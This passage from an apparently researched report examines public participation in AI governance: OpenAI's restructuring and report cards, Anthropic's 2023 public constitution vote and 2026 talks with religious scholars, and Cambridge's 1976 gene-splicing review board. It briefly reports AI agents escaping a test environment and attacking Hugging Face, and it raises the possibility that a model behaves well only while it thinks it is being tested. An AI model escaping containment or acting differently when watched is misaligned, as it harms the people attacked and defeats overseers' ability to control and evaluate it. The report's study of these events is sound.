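| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
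| Uncertain or still to be determined | 3 | The company publishes an annual report |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs |

The reviewers, specialists who had followed the restructuring closely, could only presume that OpenAI was keeping eight of its commitments (second row). They could confirm five, four of which concerned visible or formal matters, such as the location of the headquarters. The fifth rested on testimony in Musk's lawsuit, where Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, said under oath that the committee had formally requested two model delays. Outsiders learned of these requests from a trial, much as they learned about Meta's research on teenagers.

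OpenAI had promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and on 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to that role. *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published about a year after the agreement, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It noted that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also still sit on the company's board.

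Neither document is the report card that the commission had in mind. Both come from open critics of OpenAI, who measured its conduct mainly against the agreements with the attorneys general rather than the commission's proposals, and who did not grade its competitors. The two groups behind the September review, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, both appear on the commission's list of participants, but taking part in 2025 had not given them the information they wanted in 2026.

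### The question of control

In April 2025, Goldman suspected that talk of philanthropy would distract from who controls the company. The commission instead went beyond its instructions. It wrote that AI was "too consequential" to be left to the private sector, and asked for a nonprofit with guaranteed funding, directors loyal to its mission and continued supervision by the attorneys general. Zingale told the Associated Press that AI was too important to entrust to any one sector, including government.

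This was a substantive answer, but OpenAI had already conceded the main point in May. It was still undecided how much of the company the nonprofit would own and how independent its directors would be. The commission asked for a fair valuation of the nonprofit's assets and strong rules on conflicts of interest, but it suggested no figure and did not call for separate boards. OpenAI was also not required to follow any of the commission's advice.

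OpenAI told critics that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", and the October agreement supports this, at least formally. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, who may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and the nonprofit's safety committee can stop a release. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the original plan. The attorneys general probably deserve more credit for the improvement than the commission does, because OpenAI had a strong interest in securing their agreement.

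Critics doubt that the nonprofit uses these powers enough. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta to revisit the agreement because of evidence from Musk's trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). At that trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said it was the company that ensures safety. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The commission had wanted the nonprofit to do both philanthropy and oversight, but OpenAI has built up the philanthropy much more visibly.

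In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reviewers could not establish whether the safety committee had known about earlier warning signs. In November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI and its Foundation. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

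Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). No court has yet tested these claims. The commission had described supervision by the attorneys general as a strength of OpenAI's structure, and the 2025 agreement entitles Bonta's office to quarterly meetings with the company's senior staff. If his accusation is correct, even this access was not enough to get him the answers he wanted.

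## Anthropic's public vote of 2023 and its meetings with religious thinkers in 2026

While OpenAI's commission advised the company on how to spend charitable money, Anthropic has twice asked outsiders how its chatbot Claude should behave. In 2023 about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a model constitution. They produced a complete set of rules, and Anthropic used one of them in its product. In 2026 the company invited priests, rabbis, monks and scholars to discuss Claude's character with its staff. These discussions prompted an experiment that sounds promising, though Anthropic has published very little about it.

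### A thousand people write rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic trained Claude with a method called Constitutional AI. Engineers write a list of principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." A grading model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Training then makes Claude more likely to give that kind of answer. Members of the public can debate such a list even though they can't adjust the billions of numbers in a model. Anthropic's employees had written Claude's list, borrowing partly from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In a 2023 blog post, *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company acknowledged that this gave its employees an "outsized role" in choosing Claude's values.

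Anthropic ran the vote with the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that organises public input on AI. The paper *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match them by race. Participants also had to have read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people in trial runs without this filter were confused and submitted off-topic remarks. The filter made the exercise workable, but it would probably have excluded a tenant who had never thought about chatbots until her city put one on its housing website.

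Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements by other participants. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them drawn from Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that no constitution could fulfil, such as one that AI should report illegal activity. It also removed a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records. This left 275 statements. Anthropic conceded that reasonable people could disagree with some of these removals.

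### From votes to rules

Software sorted the participants by their voting patterns into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. A simple count would have let the larger group outvote the smaller one, so the organisers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, a measure called group-aware consensus. If 98% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about 81% of all participants would have agreed, but the score would be only 0.98 × 0.50, or 0.49.

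The organisers worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. That put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have narrowly missed it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, objects that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers that objection, because the smaller group could block a statement by itself, but a minority too small for the software to identify had no such protection. The method also excluded the questions on which the two groups disagreed most. Participants proposed both that AI should put the common good above individual rights and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither statement was adopted, so the public's rules left the model without a rule for resolving that conflict.

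Staff merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for the grading model. About half of the resulting ideas matched Anthropic's. The public cared more about balance and objectivity and about people with disabilities, and preferred describing good behaviour to forbidding bad behaviour. One of the public's rules, absent from Anthropic's list, favoured answers that give information only with high confidence that it is right. A chatbot that followed this rule well might have told the tenant to check her eviction deadline instead of inventing one.

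### Two models with different constitutions

Anthropic then trained two small models on the same data with the same settings, so they differed only in their constitutions. Huang and colleagues compared the models on standard tests. They also paid people to chat with both and choose the better answers.

| Test | Public's rules | Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects, correct | 72.3% | 72.4% |
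| School mathematics problems, correct | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The ratings work like chess ratings, so the only noticeable gap, 22 points for harmlessness, means that people would prefer the model with Anthropic's rules about 53 times in 100. Huang and colleagues call the difference barely statistically significant, while Anthropic's blog post reports no significant difference.

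Another test used questions that a model could answer only by guessing from a stereotype. The model with the public's rules showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability, where the public's emphasis on accessibility may have helped. It was also more likely to answer questions about facts that some people dispute. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

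When the models answered political questions from American opinion surveys, the model trained on the public's rules gave answers 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every political group, from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give an opinion. The participants apparently wanted a neutral assistant rather than one that shared their views.

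None of the tests measured whether either model followed its constitution. Anthropic had also trained both models on the same prompts. It later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's rules may not have applied to those prompts. The rule about confidence, for example, can't have much effect if few of the training prompts lead a model to guess.

### One rule adopted

The organisers had told participants that their input would become rules to train a chatbot. Anthropic trained a research model on those rules but kept its own constitution for the Claude that customers use. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it added one principle from the experiment, which encouraged respect for disability rights.

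Poor performance can't explain this, because the public's rules did about as well as the company's. Anthropic had other reasons for caution, since a thousand Americans do not represent Claude's users around the world and nobody had worked out what a model should do when two of the rules conflict. But the company doesn't appear to have explained why it passed over the rest.

Anthropic published the votes, the code and a list of its own judgement calls, so outsiders can at least check how a submitted statement became a rule or why it didn't. O'Neill asked for something close to this when she wrote that the public should be able to trace a claim to its source.

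OpenAI tried something similar with its Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and software turned these disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. The changes included updated guidance on political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI therefore acted on its survey more directly than Anthropic did on its vote, but it never showed participants the final amendments to ask whether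 it had understood their views.

### Two days in a board room

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution of about 29,000 words, written by its in-house philosopher, Amanda Askell, and other employees after consulting outside experts. The company was now trying to give Claude a good character that would hold up in situations no rule covered. Such a character is hard to put to a vote one statement at a time, and it is also hard to explain. Quartz reports that at an earlier lunch in Washington, conservative thinkers asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether Claude's ethics were Christian, Aristotelian or Nietzschean, and he said he wasn't sure.

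On 30 and 31 March 2026, about 15 Christian scholars, clergy and business people met Anthropic staff at its headquarters in San Francisco. One of them, Greg Cootsona, is a Presbyterian minister who runs an organisation called AI and Faith. He was invited by email and described the visit in the organisation's *Near the Room Where it Happens*. Brian Patrick Green, who teaches technology ethics at Santa Clara University, said in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* that his invitation came through a friend of a friend.

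The guests spent most of their time with Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, according to *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026), a Washington Post article reprinted by Business Report. Staff wanted to know how Claude should talk to people who were grieving or at risk of harming themselves, and what attitude it should take to being shut down. The group also discussed whether a chatbot could be a "child of God". Some employees did not want to rule out that they were making a creature to which they owed something, while others found that way of thinking unhelpful.

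Cootsona's notes record several outputs in which Claude seemed to despair. After failing to create some files, it wrote, "I am broken. I cannot fix this." Staff, visibly pained, said that users' treatment of Claude becomes part of its character and that abuse could lead to replies like these. They may be right, but Claude could also have picked up such language from the many unhappy programmers whose writing is in its training data.

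The discussion of self-harm showed how hard it is to turn religious advice into training. At another meeting, a Catholic had suggested that Claude remind a despairing person that they are a child of God and can return through repentance. A Buddhist had said that the problem is attachment and that people have no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to combine the two views, and Cootsona wondered how that could be done.

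Cootsona had hoped to get near the room where the important decisions happen, and concluded that "there's actually no single room where AI decisions are made." Calvin French-Owen had described OpenAI similarly. One employee also surprised Cootsona by saying, "We can't answer these big questions ourselves." Green was less sure what would follow. He said everyone at his meeting had listened with interest, but people also wondered what to do with what they had heard.

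### More guests and more secrecy

Anthropic expanded its meetings in April to include Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Mormons and Greek Orthodox Christians. In Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering*, Jenna Nicholas, a Baha'i investor, described a two-day gathering held that month. Participants discussed how to train Claude to reduce loneliness rather than deepen it. The room went quiet after one woman said she had told Claude to take all the time it needed, and that it had replied with something like gratitude for the chance simply to be. The story is better evidence of what moved the guests than of what Claude is like, because a model trained on human conversation would be likely to reply graciously to a kind remark.

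By 19 May 2026, scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups had taken part in the meetings. *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics* (Ramesh, 2026) names Swami Sarvapriyananda among those consulted.

Most of the first-hand accounts are favorable, but they come from people who were free to write them. Cootsona's group followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Other guests faced stricter terms. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that Anthropic had dozens of scholars sign nondisclosure agreements and demanded that key parts of many conversations stay confidential. It also reports that the company used the meetings to argue that Claude could be conscious. Green had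 told The Washington Post that this question was not central in March. Without a published record, outsiders can't tell whether the meetings differed or the guests understood them differently.

### A reminder in the middle of a task

Anthropic has described one experiment that came out of the talks. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, participants kept returning to how other people shape moral development. A mentor can serve as an outside conscience for someone under pressure to act against their values. Anthropic's researchers wondered whether a model could use something similar, so they gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a brief reminder of its ethical commitments.

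Anthropic says in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) that Claude tended to call the tool just before a consequential action, often noting its own conflict of interest. When researchers built the tool into the loop in which Claude decides what to do next, Claude misbehaved at "markedly lower rates" on several internal tests.

Anthropic gave no figures in May, so misbehaviour might have fallen from 40% of runs to 10%, or from 2% to 1%. The company promised more results soon but does not appear to have published any numbers since. It also did not say which tests it used, whether the tool made Claude slower or less useful, or whether any released version includes it.

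The company says it doesn't yet know how much of the effect comes from the reminder and how much from stopping to reflect. Researchers could separate the two by giving some copies of Claude a tool that returns the reminder and others a tool that returns a line about the weather. If both groups behaved equally well, the moral content would have added nothing. A model given an ethics tool might also treat the situation as a test of its ethics, and behave better only while it does so.

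In separate work on training, Anthropic's alignment researchers were surprised to find that Claude misbehaved much less after practising with more varied instructions and with tools that were useless for the task. That result concerns training rather than reminders, but it suggests that tools can also affect a model in unexpected ways, which is a reason not to accept the scholars' theory of conscience too quickly.

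Even so, this is a clear case of engineers learning something useful from outsiders. It did not require the scholars to understand neural networks or the researchers to agree with them about souls. The researchers could test the idea within weeks, and nobody had to force the company to try it.

### Who chooses the guests and the questions

Anthropic decides whom to invite, what to ask and what to do with the answers. An anthropologist interviewed for Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) warned that such efforts can favour some traditions and distort others. Religious groups also disagree with one another about what matters, as Rabbi Diana Gerson pointed out after a separate meeting in New York. Anthropic and OpenAI joined faith leaders there who hope to agree on principles for the whole industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly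 to religion* covers that meeting and several critics of the trend.

Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objects that the talks with religious thinkers take the building of these systems for granted. "We need to question whether we want to be building these things at all," he said. Christopher Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who leads its interpretability team, had heard a different message from faith leaders. In remarks at the Vatican (2026) at the launch of Pope Leo XIV's letter on AI, he said they shared a conviction that "if this technology is coming, it must go well". Baker questions whether it should come at all, and a company is unlikely to put that question on the agenda.

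Anthropic replies that it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition and that Claude should draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor". It also plans to consult lawyers, psychologists, writers and civic institutions. Consulting more groups would make the advice more varied but would not give any of them a say in the decision.

### The charge of ethics-washing

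Ethics-washing means using talk about ethics to improve a company's reputation without changing what the company does. Anthropic had reasons to want outside support in 2026. It had refused to let the American military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Trump administration had barred government departments and contractors from using its technology. Green said that some Christian guests at first wondered whether the company was looking for political allies. Green, who had also reviewed the new constitution, joined other Catholic scholars in a court brief supporting Anthropic against the government. He may simply have agreed with the company, but such support benefits Anthropic whatever its motives for the meetings.

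All four participants who spoke to The Washington Post thought Anthropic was sincere. Green told Scientific American that the meetings were not ethics-washing, and that religious thinkers would soon notice if they were. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, called the companies' interest in religion a distraction at best. Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on the dangers of AI, saw both public relations and earnest questioning in that interest.

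Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, doubts that it makes sense to ask whether executives are sincere, and would rather judge them by their actions and their business incentives. This seems the better approach, because Anthropic could be sincere and still ignore the advice whenever it costs money. The reminder tool counts in the company's favour by that test, but only slightly until Anthropic publishes the results.

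At the Vatican, Olah came close to agreeing with Véliz when he said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, however good its intentions. He asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". The nondisclosure agreements are hard to reconcile with that request, because a scholar who has signed one may be unable to tell anyone except Anthropic that it is failing.

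### How Claude forms its users

The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists and funds AI prototypes, complains instead that Anthropic asked the religious traditions how to form Claude's character but did not ask as seriously how Claude forms the character of its users. Someone who brings a half-finished thought to a chatbot gets back a well-phrased answer and skips the practice of working the thought out. The institute argues that although no single instance matters much, over years people may lose the ability to judge for themselves, and that the better Claude's answers become, the harder it will be to avoid relying on them.

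The argument also challenges Anthropic's main defence of its neutrality. The company says it won't impose one way of life and wants Claude to draw on many. That approach assumes people can still weigh different values and choose between them. Religious schools and monasteries have long experience of teaching people to do things for themselves, so the guests were well placed to answer a question the institute thinks Anthropic should have asked.

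The institute's writer asked two Anthropic employees about this. Jack Clark, a co-founder, said the company had not measured whether people think better after using Claude. He suggested that Claude could prompt them to form their own views, or encourage them to return to their diaries, friends and families. Chloe Lubinski, who leads the work with religious and philosophical traditions, called it a vital question but said the answer lay across society, beyond the AI companies.

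Lubinski is right that a company should not decide by itself what kind of people its customers become. But Anthropic does choose how readily Claude gives a finished answer, and it could measure the effects of that choice. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 56% feared becoming mentally dependent on AI, the most common fear after job losses. The Cosmos Institute offers no measurements either, so the size of the harm is unknown. Nicholas's account shows that the guests did discuss Claude's effects on people, at least on their loneliness.

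### Why participation seldom reaches the product

Employees at AI companies had described the obstacles to public participation before any of these exercises. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine practitioners from AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They found that companies consulted the public piecemeal, and that these consultations gave participants no power over decisions and had "little ongoing impact" on the companies.

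Participation takes money and time, and the employees who organise it often work apart from the teams that build the product. Some of these employees worried about exploiting the people they consulted. Companies had no incentive to disclose what they had tried. Companies that make general-purpose chatbots also have no obvious group to consult, unlike a company that makes software for hospital wards, which can ask nurses and patients.

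The study used only twelve interviews, and the researchers found some interviewees through their own contacts or because of a known interest in the subject. These were the people most likely to favor participation, which makes their frustration more convincing. The longer version of the study, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023), notes that companies were also dismissing the staff who might have done this work. Meta dissolved its responsible innovation team in September 2022, and Microsoft laid off its whole ethics and society team in March 2023.

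Some of this has changed. Companies can now use public input to revise a specific document, such as a constitution or a Model Spec. A reviewer at OpenAI, for example, can amend a sentence in response to a survey. Anthropic's guests in 2026 met the researchers who study and train Claude, not just a department with no influence on the product. The companies also consult more people, and OpenAI has reused the prompts from its 2025 survey to study what people look for in a good answer.

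The companies still keep every decision for themselves. OpenAI's reviewers could reject any amendment, Anthropic could confine the public's rules to a research model, and the religious thinkers had no vote. None of these participants had the real influence over a decision that a board of ordinary citizens had in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976. Sharing control is also technically difficult. The organisers of the 2023 vote doubted they could have trained a model on a constitution without close help from the engineers who invented the method. A public that writes its own rules would still depend on the company to put them into the model, and nobody has yet built a reliable test of whether the company has done so.

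## How residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, judged gene-splicing research in 1976

In 1976 nine residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, none of whom did laboratory research, spent months examining whether Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could safely carry out a new kind of genetic experiment in their city. The city council had halted the riskier experiments, and it later turned the group's advice into law. Some people who want the public to have a say over AI cite Cambridge as a model, and add that its rules helped make the city a world centre of biotechnology.

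### A laboratory in a crowded city

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies it and may also produce any protein it codes for.

Some biologists feared that an altered bacterium might escape and cause a new disease. In 1974 they called for a pause on the riskiest experiments, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, to work out how research could continue. Stilgoe points out in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation* that the researchers who would have to follow the resulting principles also set the meeting's agenda. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, then wrote guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1 to P4, the most secure. The guidelines applied only to work the NIH funded.

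Harvard wanted to convert part of its Biological Laboratories into a P3 facility. In February 1976 it advertised a public meeting in a local newspaper's classified section without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) traces how the news got out anyway. Several Harvard biologists objected to the plan, and one said he would move his offices if the university went ahead. Worried scientists invited a city councillor to an internal review, and in June the Boston Phoenix ran a cover story. The chair of Harvard's biohazards committee, trying to calm fears about Cambridge, had told the paper that if an organism escaped, "we might as well be talking about the world."

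Mayor Alfred Vellucci heard the story. He had fought Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He enjoyed these fights, but he also had reasons to worry. His voters lived in industrial East Cambridge, and he suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work in the city. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre.

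### Two hearings and a halt

The council held its first hearing on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. Hundreds of people packed into City Hall, and the meeting lasted until about 2 a.m., according to Shugart (2026) in *Cambridge Once Fought Harvard's DNA Research. Now There's a Play About It*. Protesters carried signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation." When councillors asked whether the risk was zero, scientists answered in probabilities, and Cambridge Day (2026) reports that this was poorly received.

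Vellucci warned that a "Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory, but he also asked better questions, such as what scientists poured into the sewers. He asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, who lived in Brookline, how he would feel if the laboratory were there. The dean conceded that he would sympathise with him. Scheffler argues that such questions shifted the debate to local public health. Biologists had considered hazards inside the laboratory and to humanity in general, but hardly any to people living nearby. Once councillors saw the experiments as a local health matter, they could use the city's long-standing power to stop nuisances and causes of disease.

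After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Later writers usually say the moratorium lasted six months, so the council presumably extended it. The scientists complied. Robert Neer, who later chaired the city's biohazards committee, told Cambridge Day that their compliance was noble but that residents took it as an admission of guilt.

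### Nine residents and 75 hours

The council asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Sullivan (1976) told the councillors in a letter that he had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He had also rejected a panel of scientists because the experts were divided and he doubted he could find any without fixed views.

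He chose a former mayor who ran a business, a former councillor, a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a Catholic hospital, a public health nurse, a member of a neighbourhood committee, a university specialist in urban policy and two doctors. None was an expert in molecular biology, but several knew a good deal about infection or safety. One of the doctors, the acting health commissioner, chaired the board and gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

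Sullivan asked them only whether P3 research on recombinant DNA in Cambridge could harm public health there. They could hire consultants with his approval and ask to see laboratory designs and reports from the universities' safety committees.

*Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony over more than four months, in open and closed sessions. Witnesses included NIH officials, famous advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. Board members cross-examined experts on both sides, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. They also visited MIT, where the biologist Phillip Sharp explained what researchers planned to do. "I think we built a relationship," he recalls in *From Controversy to Cure*.

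According to Sheldon Krimsky, the urban policy specialist, the members noticed that scientists who called the research free of risk often argued from analogy or evolutionary theory, with little data. They also noticed that results from tests under ideal conditions might not hold in a working laboratory, and that an escaped organism might take years to make anyone ill. Because of that possible delay, the board asked for a national register of laboratory workers to make long-term health studies possible. A careful listener can spot gaps like these without knowing how to splice a gene, especially after a rival expert points them out.

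The members agreed in December that the research should go ahead under stricter rules than the NIH's. They added that such decisions "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment."

### What the 1977 ordinance required

The council adopted the board's proposals on 7 February 1977. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci first tried to ban the research completely, but his amendment failed and he joined the other eight councillors in voting for the ordinance. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work, and added further safeguards.

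| Subject | What Cambridge added |
|---|---|
| Training | A manual of procedures for the city to review, and compulsory safety training for all laboratory staff |
| University safety committees | Seats for technicians and for at least one outsider approved by the city's health board |
| Bacteria in P3 experiments | Only weakened strains that the NIH had certified at a level called EK2 |
| Testing | Checks on the purity of the strains and on whether the new organisms resisted common antibiotics |
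| Workers' health | Attempts to detect the organisms in workers' intestines, and reports to the city on unusual illnesses |
| The most hazardous work | A ban on anything that needed more than P3 and EK2 |

A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and inspect laboratories. The city could fine violators only $200 a day, a small sum for Harvard, but it could also close their laboratories.

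Some of these rules drew on knowledge that senior scientists lacked or had not acted on. In spring 1976 the MIT chapter of Science for the People had surveyed 150 technicians, students and others, and reported poor training and a lack of clean places to eat. Technicians now had seats on the committees that dealt with such problems.

### What participants made of it

George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and his colleague Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them (*DNA Eventually*). Wald praised its "sober judgement". But David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to his provost that Cambridge forbade experiments that the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert feared delay and took some of his gene-cloning work to Porton Down, a British centre for research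 on biological weapons.

Krimsky concluded that ordinary citizens could grasp a complex technical dispute and reach a sensible decision. Park and Thacher agreed, but thought the conditions that made this possible would be rare. Another city manager might have chosen worse members, and the board had depended on a vocal minority of local scientists who challenged their own institutions. Park and Thacher also regretted that the board had not asked who would profit from genetic engineering.

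Neer said in 2026 that the rules had turned out to be "pretty easy to follow". Recombinant DNA research has caused no known public health crisis, even in places without Cambridge's extra safeguards, so the safety record cannot show that those safeguards were necessary. The board's decision still looks reasonable, because in 1976 nobody had the data to rule out the danger.

### Did the rules help build an industry?

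Sam Lipson, the city's director of environmental health, argued in *The Cambridge Model* in 2003 that oversight had been good for business. Officials of Biogen, a Swiss-based genetic engineering company, had said the city's established rules were part of its appeal when asked why they would choose a place with such a history. Lipson helped run the system he was praising, and a company seeking a permit has an incentive to compliment the regulator.

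Scheffler found better evidence in Biogen's internal papers from 1980. An executive preferred Cambridge, despite its stricter rules, because the dispute there was over while neighbouring cities remained uncertain. Biogen even told Cambridge that the city had accidentally repealed its own ordinance in 1978. The council revived the review board, as McKibben reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (1980). Biogen then negotiated new rules for commercial work. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but opposed a full permit review every year, which could have closed an expensive plant at any time. The council passed the new rules in 1981 with an annual inspection instead.

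Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules on gene-splicing. About 200 residents came to question its scientists, and the city refused a permit and considered a complete ban. The company then moved into a hospital building in Boston, where its arrival prompted another fight and a new ordinance. In 1982 it settled in Cambridge, partly because the Boston site had no room for manufacturing.

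Banks also wanted certainty, because laboratories cost up to four times as much as ordinary offices and were hard to reuse. They asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a borrower had city approval. The industry's lobby later urged other towns to copy the ordinance.

There are other explanations for the industry's growth. The same Biogen papers described closeness to Harvard or MIT as "of key importance", and the founders of the Genetics Institute wanted to be within 15 minutes of Harvard. East Cambridge had a large empty site that the city had cleared for a NASA headquarters that never came. A 1980 limit on property taxes made the city keen to attract commercial tenants. The property developer David Clem also mortgaged his home to help build laboratories and accepted tenants whom other landlords thought too risky. The Metropole's *David Clem* (2023) describes him as the largest developer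 of biotechnology research space east of the Mississippi. Biotechnology also flourished around San Francisco, where companies looked for towns with looser rules.

The industry probably grew in the Boston area mostly because of the universities, and probably settled in Cambridge rather than Somerville partly because of the rules. The evidence supports the claim that companies preferred settled rules to an unresolved fight, but it doesn't show that they preferred strict rules to none. The review board deserves only some of the credit, since Biogen helped shape the version of the rules that companies accepted.

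Money also changed minds in the city. Vellucci voted against the 1981 rules, but before a 1982 hearing he privately told the head of the Genetics Institute, "I'm going to roast you", and added that he wanted the company in Cambridge.

### Could a similar board judge AI?

Michael John Gorman, the director of the MIT Museum, thinks Cambridge is a good precedent for AI. In an article excerpted in *Michael John Gorman Publishes Op-Ed in the Observer* (2026), from MIT's Program in Science, Technology, and Society, he argues that the public can help write the rules for a powerful technology without banning it or leaving it to its makers. He also acknowledges that the main difficulty with the comparison is that a handful of laboratories used recombinant DNA in 1976, whereas AI is already in clinics, courts and classrooms.

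Cambridge could inspect or close a laboratory within its borders, but if a town refuses permission for a data centre, its residents will still use chatbots that run elsewhere. Gilbert could take his experiments abroad even in the 1970s, and an AI company could move its work more easily than a biologist could move a P3 laboratory.

The council's power also gave the universities a reason to answer questions, because they wanted to restart their experiments. The outsiders whom OpenAI and Anthropic consulted could not delay anything. But legal power is of little use if nobody exercises it. Lipson wrote that Boston University could withhold details of a planned biodefence laboratory because Boston, which had an ordinance almost identical to Cambridge's, had let its enforcement committee lapse.

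The halt gave the board time to learn. If an AI company kept training and releasing models during a four-month inquiry, few people might still be using a model by the time a board understood it well.

They would also need to hear experts disagree. In Cambridge, Harvard and MIT professors publicly opposed research at their own universities. AI researchers argue in public about the dangers of AI in general, but the people who know most about an unreleased model usually work for the company that made it. Outsiders who learn more may have signed nondisclosure agreements, as some of Anthropic's religious guests did.

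Sullivan's question was narrow enough for nine people to answer, while "Is AI safe?" is too broad. But whoever narrows the question can leave out what worries people most. The Cambridge board set aside the ethics of genetic engineering, though its members wrote that society needed to debate them. Blue and Hogan (2024) make a related criticism of the Future of Life Institute, whose invitation-only conference to draw up principles for AI repeated some of Asilomar's faults.

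A city deciding whether to put a chatbot on its housing website would meet more of these conditions than a city trying to judge AI as a whole. The council controls the purchase and can postpone the launch. It could ask residents to check how often the chatbot gives tenants the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction, and they could question the company's engineers as well as housing lawyers who had tested it. If the findings were bad, the council could refuse to buy the product, although it could not make the company fix the model for anyone else.

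## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and what scoring companies changed

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they tell the public and publishes a ranking. Its researchers have no power to halt anything, unlike the Cambridge city council, so they hope that customers, journalists and embarrassment will push companies to disclose more. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that can serve as the base for many products, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

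A team from Stanford and several other universities has published the index three times since October 2023. Rishi Bommasani, one of the team's leaders, hoped that comparison with competitors would motivate companies to disclose more, according to *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an announcement from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

### How the index works

The index has 100 indicators, each scored one or zero. In the 2025 edition, 34 cover what went into making the company's main model, such as data, human labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company released it. The other 36 cover downstream use, meaning who uses the model, what they use it for and how the company enforces its rules.

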